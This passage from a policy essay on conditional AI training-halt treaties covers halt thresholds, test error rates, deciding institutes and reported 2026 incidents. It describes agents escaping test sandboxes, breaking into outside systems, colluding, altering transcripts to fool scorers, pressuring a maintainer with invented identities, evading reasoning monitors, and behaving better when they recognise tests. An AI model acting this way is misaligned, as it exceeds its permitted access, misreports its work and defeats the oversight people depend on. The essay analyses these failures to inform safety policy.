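Waiting to halt training until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if a false alarm is as harmful as a missed one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. They don't propose 5% as a threshold for halting, but using it as one would imply that failing to halt when the danger is real is only 19 times as harmful as halting needlessly.

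The TIME essay's limit of 0.002% a year follows from fairly ordinary assumptions if loss of control would kill everyone, though it looks extreme by comparison. If a halt costs $1 trillion, the limit implies that loss of control would cause a net loss of about $50,000 trillion, or roughly $6 million for each of the world's eight billion people. Regulators in rich countries use values in this range for a life saved. If loss of control had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone, and the other cases cost little, the threshold would be about 0.2%.

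The formula gives different states different thresholds. If Arden has most of the leading companies, its loss from a needless halt, relative to its loss from a missed alarm, might be four times as large, which would raise its threshold from 1% to 3.9%. Arden and Belmar could then agree that the risk is 2% and still disagree about whether to halt. *L* shrinks if a halt only postpones the danger, or if someone continues training in secret. If stopping takes time, the parties need some extra margin.

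### Why most alarms could be false

A test result doesn't directly give the probability of danger. Bayes' rule combines the result with the *prior*, the probability before the test:

P(danger given an alarm) = P(alarm given danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

Suppose that one model in a hundred would lead to loss of control within a year if training continued. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Nobody will test 10,000 frontier models, but that number makes the proportions easy to see:

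| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. The test is fairly good, but safe models so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the alarms.

With a threshold of 1%, the parties should still halt after every alarm, because the 15% chance that an alarm is real is well above it. But if the alarms are independent, there is a 61% chance that the first three are all false, and governments that had stopped their industries three times for nothing might ignore the fourth.

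The test also misses ten dangerous models among the 9,415 that pass without an alarm, or about one in 940. That rate is more than fifty times the TIME essay's limit, so passing the test couldn't support a safety case at that limit.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 10%, an alarm means a 67% chance of danger. With a prior of 0.01%, it means about 0.2%, which is below the 1% threshold. Nobody can calculate the prior from past cases of loss of control because there have been none. Two competent experts could therefore accept the same test result and disagree about whether to halt.

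If a second, fully independent test also raised an alarm, the probability of danger in the original example would rise from 15% to 77%, but a rule requiring both alarms would catch only 81% of the dangerous models. Two institutes running the same test may also make the same mistake, in which case the second alarm would add less evidence.

### Combining the indicators

The parties should learn more from different kinds of evidence than from repeating one test. Huang and colleagues combine 29 tasks into a single loss-of-control score. The tasks measure 13 aspects of behaviour in three groups: motives that conflict with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The researchers multiply the three group scores, so a model gets a high overall score only if it scores fairly high in each group.

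They then compared the scores of 13 models with the models' behaviour in 400 contained simulations. A simulation counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and another AI model, acting as a monitor, did not detect it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but it fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, so a trigger based on capability alone would have treated them alike, but GPT-5.2 failed less often because it was worse at evading monitoring.

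This evidence is useful but not yet enough to define a trigger. With only 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built the simulations from the same aspects that make up the score, which probably makes the score look more predictive than it would be in the real world. And even if the score ranks models correctly by risk, the correlation doesn't show at what score training should stop.

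The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says researchers can't easily tell when a model would be likely enough to undermine control that mandatory measures would be justified. Even with an agreed threshold, capabilities may interact in ways that make it hard to know when a model has crossed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority.

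### A sudden jump

The hardest case for any trigger is a model that crosses every capability threshold in one training run. Suppose a company in Belmar begins a 100-day run with a new algorithm. Its previous model showed no dangerous capabilities in tests. Belmar's institute tests the new model every 30 days and finds none on day 30. By day 45, the model can evade monitoring, copy itself and resist shutdown.

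The compute trigger does not fire because the new algorithm needs only 10²⁶ FLOP. The automation trigger does not fire either, because nobody has used the model for research yet. The expert panel has seen only harmless results and gives a low estimate. The capability trigger starts the halt on day 60 at the earliest, after the model has had fifteen days in which it could have escaped. The incident trigger fires only if the model does something that people notice.

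Only the safety-case clause could stop the run before it starts, and even that might fail. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm, and that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability appears. A sudden jump in capability makes the second assumption false. If Belmar's institute had accepted a safety case based on these assumptions, the run would have gone ahead.

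Some jumps in scores are partly a product of the test. If passing requires ten steps in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will pass about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it will pass about 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a leap in the final score, which testers could anticipate by scoring each step separately. Scoring the steps separately wouldn't help in Belmar if they all improved together between two tests.

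Daily tests would cut the fifteen days to one at most. It would be safer to require a safety case that assumes the model may become dangerous during training and shows that the company could still contain it, but this requirement would apply to every large training run from the first day. States that expect gradual progress have much more reason than those that expect sudden jumps to accept a duty to halt that applies only once good tests find a risk.

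## Which triggers the events of 2026 would have set off

In 2026, developers and one institute published enough about their own failures to check the draft triggers against real events. If a treaty containing all of the triggers had been in force since January, with the United States and Britain among its parties, a loosely worded incident trigger would have fired in July. The stricter one drafted above probably would not have. Whether the others would have fired depends heavily on which test or wording the parties had chosen.

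### Three incidents in July

The largest incident began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) escaped their isolated test environments, reached the internet and, from 11 July, broke into servers at Hugging Face. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert that day led the company to start stopping the runs.

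Two evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said the agents were looking for the answers, so an authority that ruled in July would probably have had the motive wrong.

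OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

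In the third case, the operator was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities to pressure someone into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The case is awkward for a treaty that lets institutes decide whether a trigger has been met, because AISI would be judging an event it had helped to cause by allowing internet access and switching off safeguards.

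In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

### What the tests of Astra measured

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical hacking abilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model is rated "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

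Neither condition concerns whether the model obeys its operators, so the rating would not be enough for the trigger in the earlier essay. It could have led to a pause on Astra under the treaty Scholefield and colleagues proposed, which also covers misuse. Even under that treaty, the auditors might have let Astra continue, since OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough and released the model that month.

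The British institute ran a test more closely related to control, checking whether Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that hides malicious code in software other people use) in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

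Astra would have fallen just below a treaty limit of 30%, but that would be a poor basis for letting training continue. The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 48 runs per model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol completed 3. If so, a 95% confidence interval for Astra's true rate runs from about 18% to 43%. The institute also warns that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation.

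OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. The company placed tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra never did, and OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date. Both organisations tested without the cyber safeguards, so these can't explain the disagreement. The results probably differ because each organisation tested for behaviour resembling its own July incident. OpenAI checked for attacks on surrounding infrastructure, while the institute checked for fake identities and malicious code. Astra could be better at avoiding infrastructure attacks but worse at avoiding the behaviour the institute tested for. A treaty would have to name the tests in advance, and developers could then train their models to pass those particular tests.

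In December the institute published a result about capability alone. It had built a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That implies a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence, so the result would easily have set off a trigger set at 30% on this test.

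There was also no intermediate result to serve as a warning. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the first Astra model succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. But because of a set-up error, both Astra models started further inside the network than the testers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also says the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. For loss of control, evasion matters more than the break-in, because a model that people can find and switch off is still under their control.

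### The triggers applied

In the table below, "all large runs" means every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in the parties' territory. The broadest incident trigger, "any break-in", fires whenever an AI system enters computers that its operator has no right to access. The other triggers are those drafted earlier, or variations that use the tests just described.

| Trigger | Event or measurement | Date in 2026 | Does it fire? | What would have stopped |
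|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any break-in | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Yes | All large runs |
| Any break-in | Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April; disclosed 30 July | Yes | All large runs |
| Any break-in | 19 unsanctioned actions in the British institute's tests | 25–28 July | Only if attempts count | All large runs, or nothing |
| Escape, concealment, and running 24 hours after operators try to stop it | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–19 July | Probably not | Nothing |
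| Unacceptable risk from one model | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | 1 September | Yes, unless auditors accept the safeguards | Astra only |
| Unsanctioned attacks in 30% of simulated runs | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% | 28 September | No, narrowly | Nothing |
| Simulated network break-in in 30% of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | December | Yes | All large runs |
| Disabling monitoring, copying itself and surviving for 72 hours | No published result for all three together | None | Untested | Nothing |
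| AI does over half of research without direction | Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 | July | Probably not | Nothing |
| A run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Developers' incident reports give no figure | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Experts put the risk above 1% | No treaty panel to ask | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| No accepted safety case | Any large run | From 1 January | Yes, until the authority accepts one | All large runs without one |

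If any break-in had been enough to trigger the halt, the fourteen-day period would have started no later than 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. All large training runs would have ended by 4 August, three days before OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical. The halt would also have applied to companies that had reported no incident.

Some evidence bears on the untested capability trigger. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the software that monitors their written reasoning, mainly in tests where the company had told them to try. Evading a monitor when told to falls well short of the trigger, which requires a model to disable its monitor unprompted and then survive for three days.

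The evidence on automated research is a company's assessment of its own model. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and had not reached its threshold for dramatically faster research. The draft trigger instead counts hours of undirected work. A model could exceed half of those hours before it could replace the researchers, so Anthropic's finding makes it unlikely that the trigger had fired but doesn't rule it out.

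### Had the condition been met?

On one reading, the condition for a halt was met in July, but no treaty existed to require one. The agents at OpenAI found new ways out after staff had closed earlier ones, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had altered the record of what they did to fool the automatic scorer. The alterations also appeared in the transcripts that human investigators read. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. The British institute found that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people. It found no technical barrier in those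 cases that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

On the other reading, these were failures in how hacking tests were run. The operators had asked the models to break into things, removed protections that customers' versions have, and made mistakes with internet access or impossible tasks. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

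OpenAI says the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had been running on these tests. Both claims come from the company's own later tests. Much of the activity at Hugging Face ended when the agents' runs ended, which is evidence against the agents having been determined to survive.

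METR's investigation can't settle the dispute because its agreed scope left out the two things an authority would most want to know: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

Nobody lost control for good, as the second reading holds. But a trigger has to fire before that happens, so the parties could decide to halt without being convinced by the first reading. Suppose an official is 95% confident that the 2026 events were only testing failures, and puts the chance of loss of control within a year at 30% if they were something worse. The overall risk is then at least 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, which is above the 1% threshold in the earlier example but below Arden's 3.9%. She would have to be about 97% confident in the harmless explanation for her estimate to fall below 1%.

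In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, recorded more than a year before these incidents, Barten said AI was probably not yet dangerous. He does not seem to have said publicly whether the events of 2026 changed his mind. The British institute says its incident warrants "immediate attention" and should also be "interpreted with caution and nuance", which falls short of the finding required to trigger Barten's treaty.

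TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the December result reached the prime minister before he called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI. The public saw the result when GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on the market for two weeks. That same week, Britain was still recovering from an AI-assisted attack on its benefits department, and the government had not said who was behind the attack. Under an incident trigger, the authority would first have to establish whether a person had directed it.

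### The wording that separates the two readings

A few words decide which reading a treaty would adopt:

> The halt begins when an AI system breaks into computers that its operator has no right to enter.

> The halt begins when such a system is still running 24 hours after its operator first tries to stop it.

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would have triggered the first clause. Probably none of the incidents would have triggered the second, because the published accounts describe no agent that kept running for a day after its operator tried to shut it down. The second clause is also closer to the definition of loss of control, since it depends on whether people can regain control once they try.

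But under the second clause the 24 hours start only when the operator acts, and OpenAI's agents had been active at Hugging Face for days before the company knew. The clause is therefore less likely to be triggered when a company's monitoring is poor. The word "system" is also ambiguous. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's staff blocked one route and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July agents had found another way out. If "system" means each individual agent, nobody had yet tried to stop these new ones, but if it means the underlying model, OpenAI had arguably tried to contain it and failed.

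The warning scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues has a similar problem with the phrase "in real use". The Hugging Face attack belongs at level 1 if it counts as part of a controlled test. If an attack on a live company counts as real use, the attack could reach level 4, because it combined deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and pursuit of the wrong goal with concealment and measurable harm. Level 3, the latest sensible point for a halt, lies between the two.

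Negotiators could base a third clause on detection:

> The halt begins when an AI system breaks into outside computers and its operator takes more than 72 hours to discover it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents would set off a trigger based on agent activity that the operator failed to notice, and no one would have to prove what the agents wanted. Such a failure is a real precursor to loss of control, since operators can't stop what they haven't noticed. The trigger would need to specify who counts as the operator, because an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

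The detection clause would also penalise developers for searching for past incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. METR's investigators already knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, even though OpenAI risked only embarrassment from theirs. If such a report could trigger an industry-wide halt, the pressure to keep investigators out would be far greater. It might therefore be better if a late discovery required only the developer involved to prove its containment works before continuing, with the general halt reserved for systems that people have tried and failed to stop.

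## AI safety institutes as the deciding authority

Most of the triggers drafted above need someone to judge whether the evidence meets them. The essay in TIME gives this job to the AI safety institutes for three reasons: they know how to test models and can get better at it, they are public and so independent of the mostly private developers, and someone has to decide.

The institutes are skilled at testing, but their skills cover less than the job requires. They are also much less independent than the essay assumes. By late 2026, the American institute was reportedly answering to the White House, and the British one could test new models only if developers agreed. Someone does have to decide, but the institutes are only one candidate.

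### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most capable of the AI safety institutes. Under its old name, the AI Safety Institute (2024), it reported having two dozen researchers. Its budget is now about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press comparison with its American counterpart. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

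Despite its funding, the institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but point out that its access to new models depends on developers' goodwill and has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. A treaty would have to settle such disagreements. In addition, most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

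The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, but according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two anonymous former officials say the government recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

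Developers show the centre their models voluntarily, and it can't order them to stop anything. In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these practices let an organisation's own leadership decide when to start or resume a training run.

The EU's AI Office has the most legal authority. It is part of the European Commission and had more than a hundred staff in 2025. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act set these powers to begin in August 2026, and developers can challenge their use in the EU's courts.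 But the powers are designed for products sold in Europe, so the office could not withdraw a dangerous model that a company trained in California and kept for its own researchers.

China has no obvious deciding authority. The TIME essay lists it among the countries with an institute, but the work was split among the five bodies that Scholefield and colleagues mention: the research academy CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the standards committee TC260, and the Institute for AI International Governance. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations also launched a China AI Safety and Development Association, which mainly represents the country abroad and is not a regulator. The Cyberspace Administration can suspend AI services, but its rules apply to what companies offer the public and largely don't cover training in a laboratory. The treaty would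 have to specify which body casts China's vote.

There is also an international network of institutes, whose members compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no authority over its members or over companies, and China was not a founding member.

| Body | Legal basis | Access to models | Staff or budget | Who can overrule it | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no powers in statute | Voluntary | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million promised | Ministers | No |
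| US centre (CAISSI) | Part of the Commerce Department | Voluntary | $10 million a year | Commerce Department and White House | No |
| EU AI Office | AI Act; part of the European Commission | The Commission can demand it | Over 100 staff in 2025 | Commission and EU courts | Not directly; the Commission can take a model off the EU market |
| China's counterpart bodies | No single national institute as of March 2025 | Differs by body | No single budget | Government and Communist Party | No; a separate regulator can suspend public services |
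| International network | Agreement among its members | Through its members | Mostly its members' own | Its members | No |

### Names, mandates and independence

According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. It kept working on loss of control, as its directors' November 2026 letter to the prime minister shows.

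The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it duties that include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, its latest name uses "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". The network has also dropped "safety" from its name. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

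Renaming these bodies proves little by itself, but it shows how easily a government can redirect them. If the American centre still has a duty to resist foreign regulation, it would join a treaty panel with instructions to protect the companies whose training it might have to halt.

How governments treat findings they dislike matters more. The British directors' letter is the closest any institute has publicly come to the finding a conditional treaty needs. According to The Straits Times, the directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter became public because the prime minister asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A prime minister who found it inconvenient could presumably have kept it private. In Washington, the centre's safety reports stopped appearing.

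The letter also shows that an honest expert judgement can fall far short of the yes-or-no decision a treaty requires. The phrase "could advance faster" gives no probability.

Some people quoted by ABC News think being closer to the president could bring the American centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right. The president might halt a training run after a warning from a body he trusts, when he would ignore one from an independent body. But the Chinese government would probably take that warning less seriously than an independent one.

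Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence from developers either. An institute that depends on companies for access to their models has reason to avoid antagonizing them, since a company could respond to a finding that costs it billions by withholding its next model. A treaty could largely remove this problem by legally requiring companies to provide access from the first day.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

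An institute's tests are most useful for showing that a model can do something. If a model breaks out of the institute's network during a test, its developer can no longer claim that the model can't do so.

A model's failure to break out during a test is much weaker evidence than a success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats test results as lower bounds. A model can do at least what it did in the test, and it may do more with better tools, different instructions or more attempts, though nobody knows how much more. The standard for misuse is at least clear, since testers must find every route an attacker could find. For loss of control, the opponent is the model itself, which may be better than the testers at the skills they are testing.

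The AI Security Institute considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and says they provide a snapshot of capabilities and vulnerabilities. Under a treaty that halts training when danger is found, an institute could therefore report the danger, but by the AI Security Institute's account it couldn't confirm a developer's claim that a model is safe enough.

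The institutes' methods also differ. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that it and its American counterpart use different tests. A company facing a halt would raise the same objection.

Timing is another weakness, because the British institute does much of its testing shortly before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

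### Models that recognise tests

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that leading models can often distinguish a test from real use. Tests contain giveaways, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files, or a forbidden option that is too easy to take. The written reasoning of some models includes comments that a situation looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, which suggests that their good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

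This can happen even if a model isn't plotting, because developers reward good behaviour in artificial situations during training, and the model may simply learn to be cautious in them.

The effect on a trigger can be large. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 30% of real tasks but in only 2% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the institute's tests, the institute will see the action in

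0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

of trials. A trigger set at 30%, or even at 10%, would stay silent. Running more trials wouldn't help, because the institute would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

Recognizing a simulation can also cause false alarms, because a model that concludes nothing around it is real may attack a simulated target that it would leave alone in real life. The British institute warned that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation, so it is unclear whether the tests made Astra look better or worse than it is.

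Testers can respond by copying real working environments more closely, replaying records of real use, or examining what happens inside the model. Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, which voluntary arrangements don't guarantee. More capable models will probably also be better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use.

### Five institutes and one vote

Suppose five institutes each test the same model. Each has a 0.7 probability of catching a dangerous model and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm on a safe one. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

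If one alarm is enough for a halt, a dangerous model escapes only when all five institutes miss it. The probability of catching it is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. But the probability of halting for a safe model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. When the treaty requires at least *k* alarms, the probability of a halt is the sum, for *j* from *k* to 5, of

(5 choose *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ʲ

where *p* is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.1 for a safe one. The last two columns of the table drop the assumption that every institute votes honestly.

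| Alarms needed | Dangerous model caught | False alarm | Dangerous model caught if its home institute always votes "safe" | False alarm if a rival's institute always votes "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 8% | 92% | 34% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 84% | 0.9% | 65% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 0.05% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.001% | 0% | 0.01% |

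Requiring a unanimous vote to halt training would let through five of every six dangerous models, though governments might like the rule because each of them could block a halt. If one institute's alarm were enough, everyone would soon lose patience with needless halts. If the institutes tested ten harmless models a year, the chance of at least one needless halt would be 99.5%, compared with about 8% under majority voting.

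The best rule depends on how much more harmful a missed alarm is than a needless halt. In the earlier examples, one model in a hundred is dangerous, a needless halt costs $1 trillion and a missed alarm has a net loss of $99 trillion. The expected cost for each model tested is then about $0.41 trillion if one alarm is enough, $0.11 trillion if the treaty requires two, $0.17 trillion under majority voting and $0.82 trillion under unanimity. Requiring two alarms out of five is best here, and remains so as long as a missed alarm is between about 55 and 1,150 times as harmful as a needless halt. The TIME essay's limit of 0.002% implies a ratio of about 50,000, so on these assumptions, anyone who accepts that limit should want a single institute's alarm to stop training.

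The weak point is the assumption that the institutes' errors are independent. Suppose that one dangerous model in five recognises every institute's tests and behaves well in all of them, while each institute catches 87.5% of the other dangerous models. Each institute still catches 70% of dangerous models overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the five together now catch at most 80%, even if one alarm is enough. They miss at least one in five, compared with about one in 400 in the original calculation. No voting rule can fix this, because a model that passes every institute's tests triggers no alarms.

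False alarms can also have a common cause. If all five institutes ran tests with the same flaw, a majority might raise a false alarm in 10% of cases, about twelve times the rate in the table.

The standard tests that the developers request would make results easier to compare and defend, but they would also make it more likely that the institutes would all be wrong at once. A sensible compromise would be for the treaty to specify what the institutes must measure and let each build its own tests.

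Secrecy could undermine even that compromise. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results, partly because security rules may allow only the institute in a developer's own country to examine a model closely. Five institutes could then be voting on one institute's measurements. In the extreme case, every voting rule would be only as accurate as a single institute, with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate.

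That institute would also have the most reason to be lenient. If it always voted "safe", majority voting would catch 65% of dangerous models, or only 34% if an ally's institute did the same. A rival's institute might always vote "dangerous" to stop a competitor, which would make the one-alarm rule useless and the two-alarm rule much less reliable. Majority voting still works fairly well with one dishonest "dangerous" vote, which may justify its lower detection rate.

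The parties could instead exclude the home institute and require alarms from two of the other four. This would catch 92% of dangerous models with a 5% false alarm rate. But those four would need close access to the model, so the United States and China would have to let each other's testers examine their models.

### Other possible deciders

Testers can help estimate the probability of danger, but even a perfect test would not settle the political question of how much economic loss a country should accept to avoid a small chance of disaster. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the House of Commons committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the institute to supply evidence, and a separate regulator to have the power to pause high-risk training.

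Amodei has proposed a similar plan for the United States. His outline of legislation, published on 30 November 2026, includes independent testing and government authority to block models found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Neither plan is law or settles who decides between countries.

**An international agency** would avoid relying on the home institute. Scholefield and colleagues review several proposals for one, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its staff would work for all the parties, and Scholefield and colleagues think international inspections could reduce suspicion between states. States sometimes give international bodies a comparable role. The World Health Organization declares health emergencies, and the International Energy Agency makes decisions on oil stocks. But building an agency takes time. A conference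 approved the atomic agency's statute in 1956, and the treaty that expanded its mandate came in 1968. An AI agency would also need access to the most valuable secrets of American and Chinese companies, and some states may face legal limits on handing such a decision to a foreign body.

**A scientific panel** already exists at the UN, and the *International AI Safety Report* brings together experts from many countries. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think progress on climate change and biodiversity required shared scientific understanding first. They recommend several complementary reports on AI from varied contributors. Such panels are good at weighing published research and could help choose the thresholds, but they are badly suited to ruling within days on an unreleased model that they have no right to examine.

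Heads of government have the authority that scientists lack, and they have begun discussing the subject. In September 2026 a group of them issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a response for the Future of Life Institute, asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. The United States and China also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

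If leaders are free to decide whether to halt training after an institute finds loss-of-control risk, the treaty commits them to little more than a meeting. They could agree to a halt at that point without a treaty. The parties could reduce this problem by having an institute's finding start the halt unless leaders vote it down within, say, ten days. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule for disputes, under which a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

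A state can also disable a deciding body without leaving the treaty. The United States did so by blocking appointments to the same organisation's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear new cases.

A panel named in advance would be harder to disable. Suppose Arden, Belmar and Corin each nominate three experts when they sign the treaty, and each may reject some of the others' nominees. The nine members serve fixed six-year terms, no government can dismiss them, and the treaty lists a replacement for each. They vote by secret ballot on evidence from all three institutes. Governments choose the members before anyone knows which company's model the panel will judge, so they have less reason to pick people for their likely votes.

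Protection from dismissal matters because the American centre has lost its directors so quickly. Secret ballots would also make it harder for a government to punish a member who voted against its companies. But governments and companies would know for years whom to lobby or threaten. Some members' expertise would also go out of date during a six-year term. The panel would depend on the institutes' tests, so a model that had deceived all three institutes would probably deceive the panel too.

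## Earlier international regimes that wait for a trigger

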